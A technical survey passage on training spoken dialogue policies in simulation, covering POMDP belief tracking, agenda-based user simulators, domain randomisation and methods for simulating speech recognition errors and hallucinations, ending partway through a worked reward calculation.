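# Domain randomisation and robustness guarantees for learned dialogue policies

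## Dialogue policies, recognition errors and training in simulation

A dialogue policy is the rule a conversational system uses to choose its next action. For example, it determines whether an airline's telephone system books the flight a caller asks for, checks the destination first or asks the caller to repeat the request. The right choice depends on how reliable the system's input is, because speech recognition makes mistakes and callers are vague, change their minds or talk to someone else in the room. Since the late 1990s researchers have used machine learning to find such policies instead of writing them by hand, mostly by training the policy against a simulated user whose words are corrupted by a program. One way to do this is domain randomisation, in which the program draws a different kind and amount of corruption for each training conversation. Researchers hope that real conditions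 will resemble some of those drawn, and they can use both experiments and proofs to study whether this happens and what follows if it does not.

### One request, from sound to reply

A classical spoken dialogue system is a chain of components. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) follows a flight request through it. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the audio into text. It usually outputs several ranked guesses, here "Book a flight to Austin" and "Need a flight to Boston", with confidence scores of perhaps 0.80 and 0.05. Natural language understanding (NLU) converts each guess into an intent and its details, called slots. Here the intent is a flight and the slot is the destination, Austin or Boston. A belief tracker combines these results with earlier turns to estimate what the caller wants. The policy uses this estimate to choose an action,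 such as confirming Austin. A language generator words the action as "So you want to fly to Austin, is that right?" and a speech synthesiser plays it to the caller.

Suppose the caller said Boston and the recogniser heard Austin. Every later component worked as designed but passed on the wrong city. The system's confirmation question limits the damage to a wasted turn, since the caller can say no. Other policies would have done worse. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes a common scheme based on the confidence score. The system asks again when confidence is very low, confirms explicitly when it is low, and confirms implicitly when it is high, by including the city in its next question ("And on what date do you want to go to New York?"). Implicit confirmation saves a turn when the recogniser is right, but errors are slow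 to repair. A score of 0.80 might well trigger implicit confirmation, and a bolder policy would issue the ticket to Austin without confirming.

Williams also reproduces a real conversation that failed, with a travel system called the CMU Communicator. The system asked for the caller's full name, and the recogniser returned "Athens in Akron". The system asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or Athens in Greece. The caller said "Neither", which the recogniser got right, but the system apologised for not catching it and repeated the question. Two turns later it was arranging a flight from Athens, and the caller asked to start over. The recogniser made no further mistakes between misrecognising the name and the restart, but the conversation failed because the policy kept acting on a city the caller had never mentioned.

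Recognition errors occur even when the question is simple. Williams gives figures for systems then in commercial service at AT&T. On yes/no questions, the recogniser was right 99.8% of the time when callers used a word it was built to accept. But 7.7% of responses were something else (a change of subject, an aside to a colleague, a passing car), which brought accuracy down to 92.1%. When the question asked for a city and state, accuracy was 77.6%.

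### Measuring recognition errors

The usual measure is the word error rate (WER). It compares the recogniser's text with a correct transcript and divides the substituted words $S$, deleted words $D$ and inserted words $I$ by the number $N$ of words actually spoken:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

In *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026), a system transcribing body-worn camera recordings made 84 substitutions, 46 deletions and 27 insertions over 484 words, so its word error rate (WER) was 157/484, or 32.4%.

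Recognition has improved a great deal since the first learned policies, but not in all conditions. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) put WER at 15% to 30% in public spaces and cars. In *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark that simulates room acoustics, 24 current systems averaged 4.4% close to the microphone. Across a room, they averaged 10.1% with little noise, 20.5% with more and 41.3% with the most, so current systems still produce error rates in the 2013 range. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports rates from 38.7% to 94.9% when several people were talking in the background, and most of the errors were missing words.

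Word error rate (WER) weighs all words equally, so it poorly reflects how recognition errors affect a policy. If the recogniser drops "a" from "need a flight to Boston", the error is harmless, but if it turns "Boston" into "Austin", the caller may be booked to the wrong city. WER is 20% in both cases. Work on policies therefore often uses the semantic error rate, the probability that a piece of meaning passed to the policy is wrong. In *Sample efficient deep reinforcement learning for dialogue systems with large action spaces*, Weisz, Budzianowski and colleagues (2018) define it over slots, slot values and types of dialogue act (such as inform, request and deny). At a rate of 15%, each of these has a 0.15 probability of being wrong when it reaches the policy.

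A confidence score is the recogniser's estimate of the probability that an output is correct. It is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are correct. Even with a calibrated score, we cannot be sure whether a particular output is correct. Williams plots the trade-off for one deployed AT&T system, where every threshold either accepts some errors or rejects some correct results.

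### Dialogue as a decision under uncertainty

The standard mathematical model of such choices is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In a booking system, a state might be "destination known, date unknown" and an action "ask for the date". The transition probabilities then give the chance that the date is known after the next turn, and the reward might be −1 for the time the question takes. A policy maps each state to an action, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Designers use rewards to specify a goal without specifying how to reach it. Weisz and colleagues, for instance, give 20 points for a successful dialogue and subtract one per turn, so a success in six turns earns 14.

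An MDP assumes that the system knows which state it is in. After a recognition error it does not, and a partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops the assumption. The true state $s$, which includes what the caller wants, stays hidden, and the system receives only an observation $o$, the output of ASR and NLU. In place of a state it keeps a belief state $b$, a probability for every possible state. After taking action $a$ and receiving a new observation $o'$, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

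$$b'(s') = \eta \, P(o' \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum gives the probability of the new state $s'$ predicted from the old belief, the factor before it is the likelihood of the observation in that state, and $\eta$ rescales their product so that the probabilities add to one.

Suppose a caller is equally likely to want Boston or Austin, and the recogniser returns the wrong city in 20% of turns, independently each time. After the recogniser returns "Austin" once, the system's belief that the caller wants Austin is 0.8. If the system asks again and gets "Boston", the two results cancel and the belief returns to 0.5. A system that treats the latest result as the true state would instead assign Boston a probability of 1.

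The example also shows that the best policy depends on the level of noise. Williams uses rewards of +10 for the right ticket, −10 for the wrong one and −1 per question. Issuing the ticket at a belief of 0.8 then earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. Asking until one city is two answers ahead earns about 6.9 from the same point, after deducting 1 for each extra question. If the error rate is only 5%, issuing the ticket at once is better, earning 9 on average against about 8.7 for asking further.

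Williams ran a larger version, with three cities and 1,944 states, and compared a POMDP policy with an MDP policy that tracked one hypothesis. Both did worse as errors increased, and the POMDP's advantage grew. The test favoured the POMDP because its observation model had the same form as the process that produced the errors. Both used a fixed probability of confusion spread evenly over the alternatives, a pattern that real recognisers do not follow.

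### Why the users are simulated

Researchers cannot calculate the best policy for systems of realistic size, so they use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, collects rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Weisz and colleagues trained for 4,000 dialogues, even with a method they chose because it needs relatively few, and Young and colleagues say training usually takes around 100,000. The policy acts more or less at random in the early dialogues, so few people would volunteer for them.

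Recorded conversations cover too little to replace interaction when training a dialogue policy. When Schatzmann and colleagues surveyed annotated collections, these typically held about a thousand dialogues, while even trivial tasks had more than 100,000 combinations of state and action. Recordings also show only how callers responded to what the system did, not how they would have responded to a different policy. A user simulator, a program that plays the caller, can respond to whatever the policy does.

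Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues introduced the agenda-based simulator, which recurs throughout this literature, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. Each simulated user has a goal made of constraints (a bar, in the centre, serving beer) and requests (its name, address and telephone number). The agenda is a stack of things still to say, with the goodbye at the bottom. Each turn the simulator takes one or more items off the top, and the dialogue system's replies add new ones. In the published example, the user asks for a bar serving beer, and the system replies with a wine bar and a question about price. The simulator puts the answer about price on the stack and a correction on top of it, so the user says "No, beer please!" and mentions price a turn later. Designers can set the simulator's few probabilities by hand, so it needs no data to start with.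 It works with dialogue acts rather than words or sound, so a separate error model has to supply the recognition mistakes.

Forty people held 160 conversations with the resulting policy after it was trained on 60,000 simulated dialogues. The word error rate averaged 29.8%, and 145 of the conversations (90.6%) ended with a venue that met every requirement. The result shows that simulation can produce a usable policy, but because the trial included no other policy, it does not show what any particular feature of the simulation contributed. Young and colleagues are less optimistic about the method, warning that policy optimisation is extremely good at exploiting inconsistencies in a simulator, so a policy can score very highly on the simulator that trained it and poorly in real use. They suggest testing on a different simulator from the one used in training.

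### Domain randomisation, from robots to dialogue

Roboticists have the same trouble with simulated physics, and one of their remedies is to train on many variations of a simulator instead of a single version. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to Jakobi, who proposed in 1997 completely randomising every aspect of a simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomising every aspect that does. The modern work began with vision. In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a flight policy for a small drone entirely in synthetic hallways with random textures, lighting and furniture. The drone then flew down real corridors, with some collisions but fewer failures than the baseline methods. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) stated the hypothesis behind the method,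 that with enough variety in simulation, the real world may look to the model like "just another variation". They trained a network to locate objects on a table, using crude images with random colours, lights and camera positions. It was accurate to about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

In that experiment, Tobin and colleagues removed the components of their method one at a time. Only removing the random noise on the images made no difference, so the choice of what to vary mattered more than simply adding variation.

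Other roboticists randomise physics: friction, mass, the delay before a motor responds. Each of these has a rough counterpart in dialogue.

| What varies between simulated dialogues | Counterpart in robotics | Two possible draws |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Amount of sensor noise | 5% of slot values wrong; 35% wrong |
| Error type | Lighting and texture | One city replaced by another; the city missing |
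| Confidence calibration | Camera position and field of view | Outputs scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time; 50% of the time |
| User behaviour | Friction and mass | Answers only the question; volunteers three details and later changes the goal |

In POMDP terms, the first three rows change the observation probabilities and the last changes how the hidden state moves. The training range is the set of conditions the draws come from. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) model the procedure as a latent MDP, in which a hidden draw picks one MDP from a set at the start of each episode, and they stress that the policy needs memory. A policy that remembers earlier turns can work out which conditions it is in and adjust, for example by confirming more often after two contradictory answers.

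Many agents in 2026 no longer have this chain of parts. Instead, a single language model reads the conversation, picks the action and words the reply, and speech-to-speech agents take in audio without first transcribing it. Noise still enters through accents, background sound, lost audio and interruptions, all of which are varied in the voice-agent benchmark *τ-Voice* (2026). Noise did more harm to agents with a separate recogniser in *EVA-Bench* (2026), where accents and background noise together cut their task completion by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for speech-to-speech agents.

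### Three questions

The claim that noise in training makes a policy robust can mean three things, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

In the two-city example, a policy trained with recognition errors outperforms one trained without them when both are run on a noisy line. The policy trained without errors issues the ticket after the first answer, and at a 20% error rate it loses about 0.9 points per call by doing so. On a clean line, the policy trained with errors scores lower because it asks questions it does not need.

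To test whether varied noise beats one fixed level, a policy trained on varied noise has to be compared with one trained at a sensible fixed level, not one trained without noise. A policy trained only at 20% noise asks slightly too many questions at 5%. Training across both levels could correct this, but only if the policy can tell from a few short answers which noise level it faces. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, also cautions that a policy trained over very different conditions may favour actions that are safe in all of them, and so be needlessly conservative in ordinary ones.

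The hardest question is whether either advantage holds under an unmodelled shift, meaning noise that was absent from the simulation. Chen and colleagues assume for their proofs that the real environment is one of the simulated ones. In the two-city example, the errors were independent from turn to turn. Suppose instead that the recogniser turns one caller's "Boston" into "Austin" every time. After two answers the belief in Austin is 0.94, so the careful policy stops asking and issues the wrong ticket with more confidence than the hasty one. Training at a higher error rate would not help. With these rewards, a policy that has heard the same city twice never gains enough from asking again to offset the penalty for asking, whatever the error rate, and here a third answer would be misrecognised too.

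Voice agents already encounter shifts of this kind. In the simulated calls of *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), agents completed 38.7% of tasks in clean audio, 41.4% with street noise and 8.6% with a television on. Some agents mistook the broadcast for the caller and answered it. The words from the television may have been recognised correctly, so an error model that only garbles the caller's words would not produce them at any error rate. Configuration explains some of the failures, since at least two of the set-ups ran without noise reduction, but nine of the systems tested completed fewer than 5% of the television calls.

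## How speech recognition errors are simulated

The agenda-based simulator needs a separate error generator to produce the recognition mistakes. In *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies*, Fazel-Zarandi, Tiwari and colleagues (2019) sort existing generators by whether they corrupt the message as sound, phonemes (the individual sounds that make up words), text or meaning.

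| Level | Input | Procedure | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Sentence | Synthesise speech, add noise, run a real recogniser | Text with a confidence score | Slow; recognisers find synthetic speech easier than real speech |
| Phoneme | Sentence | Convert to phonemes, swap some, convert back to words | Text, often a ranked list | Needs good conversion in both directions; scores need a separate model |
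| Text | Sentence | Replace groups of words using a table of past misrecognitions | Text | Needs transcribed recordings; scores need a separate model |
| Semantic | Dialogue act | Swap the act type, slot or value | One or more dialogue acts | Fastest, but ignores how words sound and is hard to move to a new domain |

### Sound and phonemes

Fazel-Zarandi, Casale and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robust Dialog Policies in Noisy Environments*, built an audio-level error generator for MovieBot, an Alexa application that answers questions about films. They turned each simulated request into speech with Amazon's Polly synthesiser, added white noise, and ran MovieBot's own recogniser and language understanding on the result. They set the noise level so that the word error rate (WER) matched the deployed system's. The method needs no transcribed recordings, and the confidence scores come from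 a real recogniser. Its weakness is that white noise is a steady hiss, unlike the sounds in most living rooms.

Later audio generators are much more elaborate. The voice-agent benchmark *τ-Voice* uses seven synthetic voices with different accents and speaking styles, mixes in chatter or traffic, and adds about one burst of sound a minute, such as a ringing phone or a barking dog. It muffles the voice as if the caller had moved away from the microphone, compresses the audio to telephone quality and drops about 2% of the audio frames. It also inserts coughs and remarks meant for someone else in the room, such as "hold on". Designers can set each disturbance separately, to test one at a time or draw a new mixture for every call. The same simulated condition may affect recognisers differently. Accents reduced performance most overall, but one provider's agent lost 38% of its clean-audio performance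 to them while another's lost almost nothing.

In *A Framework for Dialogue Data Collection with a Simulated ASR Channel*, Stuttle, Williams and Young describe a phoneme-level error generator they built for experiments in which a person played the dialogue system. A typist transcribed the caller's speech, and the person playing the system saw only a corrupted version. The generator looks up each word's phonemes in a pronunciation dictionary and replaces some of them according to a confusion matrix, a table of how likely one sound is to be mistaken for another. It then searches for word sequences that fit the altered phonemes and are plausible English according to a language model. If the language model has too little weight, the generator returns sound-alikes that a reader can decode at once, such as "weigh two" for "way to".

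The search produces a ranked list, and choosing an entry further down gives a more corrupted sentence. Processing each utterance took one to two seconds, which is fast enough for a live experiment but slow for reinforcement learning. Simulating the errors alone for 100,000 training dialogues with five user turns each would take about six to twelve days.

### Replacing words: a worked example

Schatzmann, Thomson and Young published the standard text-level method in 2007, and Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues set out its steps. The method starts from recordings that have both a correct transcript and the recogniser's output. A program aligns the two with the fewest possible insertions, deletions and substitutions. It then counts how often the recogniser turned each fragment (any run of one or more words) into each of the others. These counts form the fragment confusion matrix.

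To corrupt a new sentence, the program first splits it into fragments, working from left to right. The next word $w$ joins the current fragment $f$ with probability

$$P(\text{join}) = \frac{\mathrm{freq}(f\,w)}{\mathrm{freq}(f)}$$

and otherwise starts a new fragment. Suppose the simulated user says "flight to Boston". In an invented set of transcripts, "flight" occurs 200 times, "flight to" 120 times, "flight to Boston" 12 times, "to" 500 times and "to Boston" 40 times. The word "to" then joins "flight" with probability 120/200, or 0.6. If it does, "Boston" joins them with probability 12/120, or 0.1. If it does not, "Boston" joins "to" with probability 40/500, or 0.08.

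| Split | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| flight to Boston | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.060 |
| flight to / Boston | 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.540 |
| flight / to Boston | 0.4 × 0.08 | 0.032 |
| flight / to / Boston | 0.4 × 0.92 | 0.368 |

Suppose the program draws "flight to / Boston". It then samples a replacement for each fragment from the confusion matrix, where the most common replacement is usually the fragment itself. If the recogniser got "flight to" right 85% of the time, and heard "Boston" correctly 80% of the time and as "Austin" 12% of the time, the program outputs the correct sentence with probability 0.68 and "flight to Austin" with probability about 0.10.

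Recognition mistakes often cross word boundaries, and fragments let the method reproduce such mistakes, which a table of single-word swaps could not do. *Data Augmentation for Training Dialog Models Robust to Speech Recognition Errors* (Wang, Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from a restaurant information service whose recogniser turned "Danish" into "the address" and "no Italian food" into "would like Italian food".

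The original method had no rule for words missing from the training transcripts. Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues match each such word to the most similarly spelled word in the matrix. They keep the original word with probability 1 − WER, and otherwise replace it with one sampled from the matched word's entries.

Domain randomisation also requires the generator to run at many error rates. Giving every word the same new error rate would erase the fact that some words are harder to recognise than others. Wang and colleagues instead scale each word's chance of being right by the same factor:

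$$\frac{1-e'_w}{1-e_w} = \frac{1-E'}{1-E}$$

Here $e_w$ is the error rate of word $w$, $E$ is the overall rate, and the primes mark the new values. Raising the overall rate from 10% to 28% multiplies every word's accuracy by 0.8, so a 5% error rate rises to 24% and a 30% error rate rises to 44%. The formula needs a cap when the overall rate is lowered, because going from 28% to 15% would raise a word's accuracy from 90% to 106%.

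This adjustment changes how often errors occur but not which words are confused with each other, so a training range built from it varies only the amount of noise. The program also draws each replacement independently, so a caller who repeats "Boston" after a misrecognition gets a new chance to be understood. It cannot represent the caller from the two-city example, whose "Boston" becomes "Austin" on every attempt, unless a designer adds a rule that makes errors persist.

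### Replacing meanings and ranking the results

PyDial, a dialogue toolkit from the CUED Dialogue Systems Group at Cambridge, simulates errors at the semantic level by randomly changing the type, slot or value of the simulated user's dialogue act. An act that gives Boston as the destination might instead give Austin as the destination, give Boston as the departure city, or ask a question. One variant uses edit distance to favour replacements with similar spelling. The program is very fast because it handles no words or audio. Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues object that such generators often make unrealistic simplifying assumptions, such as that intent errors and slot errors are independent.

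A policy that tracks beliefs can use all of a recogniser's ranked guesses, so Thomson and colleagues simulated complete lists in 2012. PyDial includes several ways to do the same. Its basic generator fills a list of fixed length, making each entry a random confusion of the true act with probability $e$. If $e$ is 0.2 and the draws are independent, a list of three contains the true act 99.2% of the time. Real lists probably contain it less often, because their entries all come from the same audio and tend to be wrong together. A policy trained on the simulated lists would learn to expect the true act in nearly every list.

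PyDial's other generators are less crude. One draws the length of the list and then takes its scores from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of positive numbers that add up to one. Another uses statistics from DSTC2, a public collection of telephone conversations about restaurants. Real systems have to decide how far to trust such a list. *Estimating probability of correctness for ASR N-Best lists* (Williams and Balakrishnan, 2009) estimates a probability for every entry and one more for the possibility that the correct answer is not on the list. A realistic simulation has to leave the correct answer off the list about as often as a real recogniser does, because choosing among the alternatives cannot help then and the system has to ask again.

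### Simulated confidence scores

Many policies depend as much on the confidence scores as on the words. The methods from 2007 and 2012 drew each score from one of two sets of real scores, one for outputs with word errors and one for outputs without. A sentence that lost only the word "a" therefore got its score from the same set as one in which "Boston" had become "Austin".

Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues trained a regression model to predict the score from the correct sentence and its corrupted version, using the words in each and the number and type of errors. On real recogniser output, the model raised the correlation with the true scores from the two-set method's 0.38 to 0.78 and cut the average error from 0.24 to 0.13. However, its predictions bunched around the middle of the scale because minimising squared error discourages extreme predictions. Extreme scores matter most for a policy,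 since they are where it should act at once or ask for a repeat.

They also tried a classifier that first picked a range, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and then drew a real score from within it. This was slightly less accurate for individual sentences (correlation 0.74, average error 0.15) but matched the overall spread of scores much better. Neither version can reproduce the effect of audio quality, because both use only text as input. A recogniser may return the same wrong words with a score of 0.3 on a bad line and 0.7 on a good one.

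### Same word error rate, different errors

Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues (2019) compared the audio and text methods on 64,830 transcribed user turns from MovieBot, holding out a quarter for testing. Their audio generator used several synthetic voices and real background noise from other conversations, at a level chosen to match the recogniser's WER. Their text generator used the fragment method with the additions described above.

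| Measure | Real recogniser | Audio-level | Text-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER relative to real | | +9% | −10% |
| Substitutions, share of errors | 48% | 37% | 53% |
| Insertions, share of errors | 19% | 5% | 16% |
| Deletions, share of errors | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| Rise in intent errors over correct transcripts | 58% | 110% | 93% |
| Rise in slot errors over correct transcripts | 63% | 77% | 62% |

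The generators matched the real WER about equally well, each coming within about 10% of it, but they differed in the mix of errors they produced. The audio version mostly lost words, whereas the real recogniser mostly replaced them. Part of the reason is that real errors also come from sources other than background noise, such as callers' accents. To reach the same WER with noise alone, the generator had to add so much that the recogniser sometimes returned nothing. The text version reproduced the mix of errors closely, as expected, because it copies its errors from the same kind of data.

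Errors from both generators harmed language understanding more than real recognition errors did. Real errors raised the rate of wrong intents by 58% over correct transcripts, while simulated errors raised it by 93% and 110%. Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues attribute the audio version's excess to its many deletions. In the text version, 15% of the errors involved one-word utterances. When the recogniser had reduced a longer phrase to a single word, the matrix could acquire implausible replacements for the phrase's individual words. Only the text version's slot errors came close to the real figure.

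They also trained a discriminator to tell simulated output from real output. The closer its accuracy is to 50%, the level expected from guessing, the more realistic the simulation. From the words alone, it was right 63% of the time for the audio method and 60% for the text method. Adding confidence scores made the simulated output easier to detect, raising accuracy to 69% for audio, 75% for text with the classifier's scores and 88% for text with the regression scores.

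Some of that difference came from common utterances. If a hundred users say the same thing and the recogniser returns the same words each time, the real scores still vary, but the score classifier puts all hundred in one range. The discriminator could use this uniformity to tell simulated results from real ones. Without such duplicates, its accuracy on the text method was 67% with the classifier's scores and 65% without scores. However, real users repeat common requests, so for those requests a policy would train on more consistent scores than it receives in deployment.

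Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues recommend the text method because it needs fewer resources, was about as realistic, and produced policies that 16 users gave the same average rating as those trained with the audio method. Their figures also show that a designer can match the WER and still train a policy on the wrong kinds of error. A policy trained with the audio method mostly learns to handle missing words, for which the obvious remedy is to ask again. With real users, the policy more often receives a wrong word, which may look plausible and which only a confirmation would catch.

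Stuttle and colleagues added car noise to air-travel requests to produce real recognition errors, and compared these with simulated errors at a similar word error rate (WER). Random deletions, insertions and substitutions harmed language understanding far more than the real errors did, while errors from their phoneme method harmed it slightly less than the real ones. A policy trained on the random errors would therefore be too cautious, and one trained on the phoneme method's errors would be not quite cautious enough.

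More recently, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) studied the amount and type of transcription noise separately in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*. They synthesised speech from transcripts of long conversations, added echo and office noise at several levels, and transcribed the result with OpenAI's Whisper recogniser. They then repaired one class of words at a time, such as nouns, verbs or names, and gave the transcripts to language models to summarise, search for answers or label by dialogue act. Repairing names usually helped most, while repairing verbs helped surprisingly little. GPT-4o-mini wrote the best summaries at low noise, but the other models overtook it as noise increased, so comparing models at a single noise level can lead to choosing the wrong one.

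In *SimClass* (2025), which simulates classroom speech with a game engine, substitutions grew most as background noise increased, while deletions (missing words) hardly changed. The recogniser had been trained on noisy classroom speech, which may explain the contrast with MovieBot. A designer who changes the recogniser therefore has to measure the mix of errors again.

### Training with simulated errors

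Simulated errors can also be used to train the language understanding model that feeds a policy. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2020 on the DSTC2 conversations, where the recogniser's WER was 27.9%. They trained a model to label each utterance with its dialogue acts, using correct transcripts with or without corrupted copies, and tested it on real recogniser output. The confusion matrix used to corrupt the transcripts came from 10,000 utterances in other domains.

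Training on copies of the data corrupted at several error rates raised the accuracy of BERT, a standard pretrained language model at the time, only from 80.8% to 81.1%. A much smaller network improved more, from 76.9% to 80.8%. When that network had only a tenth of the data, the corrupted copies raised its accuracy from 9% to 74%. This gain was so large mainly because the network had learned almost nothing without them.

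At the same WER, the smallest network reached 77.0% with random word replacement and 79.7% with the confusion matrix. A medium-sized network did slightly better with random replacement. In the smallest network, mixing three error rates beat a single rate by 1.1 points, but the mixed set contained three corrupted copies of every sentence instead of one, so the extra data may account for the gain.

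The versions with and without augmentation shared more than 90% of their errors. In about 54% of those, the recogniser's output had no word in common with what the caller said, and in another 32% it had changed the meaning. Better training of language understanding cannot restore information that the recogniser has lost, so the policy has to detect the problem and ask the caller.

### Language models and synthetic voices as generators

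Random replacement often misses the words that matter most to a booking, such as names of places. Lee, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Keyword-Aware ASR Error Augmentation for Robust Dialogue State Tracking*, use a language model to put errors in those words. For each sentence, their program retrieves similar-sounding examples from 300 hours of transcribed speech, each paired with Whisper's mistaken version, and prompts the model to corrupt the new sentence in the same way. A second prompt marks the slot values for the model to corrupt. For example, "Ashby is my destination" becomes "Ashy's my desity", and a vegetarian restaurant becomes a "veggie tarian restroom".

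A belief tracker trained on the corrupted sentences was tested on spoken requests transcribed by a relatively weak recogniser. It identified named entities correctly 51.1% of the time, compared with 45.8% without augmentation. Synthesising speech and running a recogniser on it reached only 46.3%, although its errors sounded closest to the original words. This is probably because it altered only 39% of the names, while the language model altered 95%. Translating the sentences into another language and back, which ignores sound, reached 49.2%, so errors did not have to sound realistic to be useful. The special treatment of slot values added only 0.4 percentage points, as the language model reached 50.7% without it.

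A generator that corrupts 95% of names can still be useful for a belief tracker, which needs many examples of damaged names. It would be a poor choice for training a policy unless the corrupted sentences were mixed with correct ones at a realistic rate. The best policy depends on how often errors occur, as the two-city example showed, so a policy trained with a damaged name in almost every request would learn to confirm almost every request.

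Other recent methods try to make artificial errors less uniform. *PiDA* (2026) finds that most recognition errors in Vietnamese are systematic confusions between similar sounds. It replaces syllables with others that are close to them in a numerical model of pronunciation, which requires no audio. Training on its output improved the translation of recognised speech by up to 2.04 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Unlike training on real recogniser output, it did not reduce translation quality on clean text.

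Synthetic voices pronounce words too consistently, so Yamashita, Nagatsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data Domain Adaptation for ASR*, had a language model invent alternative spellings that make the synthesiser pronounce the same word in several ways. Word error rate fell on all four specialised datasets when they trained recognisers on this speech. The technique could also make an audio-level error generator less uniform, although they did not train dialogue policies with it.

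### Errors of current recognisers

The generators of 2004 and 2007 are based on the assumption that an error is a distorted version of something the caller said. That was reasonable for recognisers that searched for the words best matching a sequence of sounds. Many current recognisers generate text piece by piece, using both the audio and the text already generated, and they can continue fluently after the text stops matching the audio, which researchers call hallucination. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) includes examples in which a sentence about a Captain Lake becomes an unrelated question about someone called Annabel, and "I will go to New York City!" becomes a string of repeated "ay".

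*Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) examined how much weight such a recogniser gives to audio and to text when it produces each word. For ordinary words, the audio gained weight in the deeper layers of the network. For hallucinated words, nearly all the weight stayed on the text in every layer. The paper also suggests that larger models may hallucinate more because they have stronger learned priors about which words come next. If so, larger recognisers could make fewer errors of the old type but hallucinate more.

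In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled parts of two speech recognisers. Bypassing the last block of the encoder, which processes the audio, changed the output on nearly every utterance, while bypassing middle blocks changed little. But the damaged recognisers produced garbled or repetitive text, and none of the 354 outputs judged was a fluent fabrication. Losing track of the audio is therefore not enough by itself to make a recogniser invent fluent text, so deliberately damaging one is not a ready way to simulate realistic hallucinations.

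Recognisers built on language models can also fail in other ways. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unwanted translation, long repetitions, the loss of most of the spoken content, and following a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it. The last is a problem for dialogue systems because callers give instructions in most turns. *Mega-ASR* (2026), which trains a recogniser on large-scale acoustic simulation, reports fewer outputs in the wrong language, fewer empty outputs and less drift in meaning than its baseline, so better simulated audio can reduce some of these failures in the recogniser itself.

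*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on hallucinations in natural speech. Paid annotators listened to 3,611 short recordings from company earnings calls and marked every word in seven recognisers' output that had no phonetic basis in the audio. Depending on the recogniser, between 21% and 44% of the outputs contained a hallucination or a repetition loop. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose recordings on which the recognisers disagreed most. On average, ten phrases accounted for 55% of a recogniser's hallucinations. All seven recognisers hallucinated "okay", "yeah" and "thank you", and six hallucinated "yes".

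In a dialogue, the system can take short hallucinated words such as "yes" as answers. If it asks whether the caller wants to fly to Austin and the caller hesitates, an invented "yes" would confirm the wrong city, even though the policy followed its safest procedure by asking for confirmation. Checking whether the text reads naturally would hardly help. Barański and colleagues measured how improbable each output was under a language model, and this separated hallucinations from correct text only slightly better than chance. WER is also a poor guide, since some hallucinations occurred in outputs with a WER of only about 6%.

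Older generators can reproduce some of these errors. A semantic generator that swaps act types can turn a "no" into a "yes", and a fragment matrix built from a current recogniser's output would contain the phrases it tends to produce. But both work by corrupting something the simulated user said, so neither produces a "yes" from silence or a sentence from a television in the room. A designer would have to add such events by hand and decide how often they occur. An audio-level generator with a current recogniser can produce them without special rules, provided that its artificial audio causes the same failures as real calls.

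Adding non-speech sounds to recordings may not reproduce the hallucinations that occur in ordinary speech. Barański and colleagues trained a hallucination detector on their natural recordings and also tested it on speech that other researchers had mixed with non-speech sounds. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 77% on the artificial mixtures and 56% on the natural recordings. This gap suggests that hallucinations provoked by added sound are easier to recognise, although part of it may arise because the two sets defined hallucination differently and the natural recordings were unusually difficult.

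## How varied noise changes what a policy learns

Training with recognition errors changes a policy only where the errors make a different action more rewarding, so the effect depends on the rewards as well as the noise. The rewards that Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues chose for MovieBot in 2017 are simple enough to work through by hand. MovieBot could execute its interpretation of a request, confirm it ("Do you want movies directed by Christopher Nolan?") or elicit the request again ("Which movie are you talking about?"). It gained 10 points for a correct execution and lost 12 for a wrong one, 3 for a confirmation and 6 for an elicitation.

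### When to execute, confirm or ask again

Let $p$ be the probability that the system's hypothesis about the request is right. To keep the calculation short, we ignore discounting and the small rewards for how a dialogue ends, and assume the system always hears answers to its own questions correctly.

Executing at once earns 10 with probability $p$ and loses 12 otherwise:

$$10p - 12(1-p) = 22p - 12$$

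Confirming costs 3. If the hypothesis is right, the user says yes and the system earns 10. If it is wrong, the user says no and the system has to elicit the request before executing it, which leaves 10 − 6 = 4:

$$-3 + 10p + 4(1-p) = 1 + 6p$$

Eliciting straight away earns 10 − 6 = 4, whatever the value of $p$.

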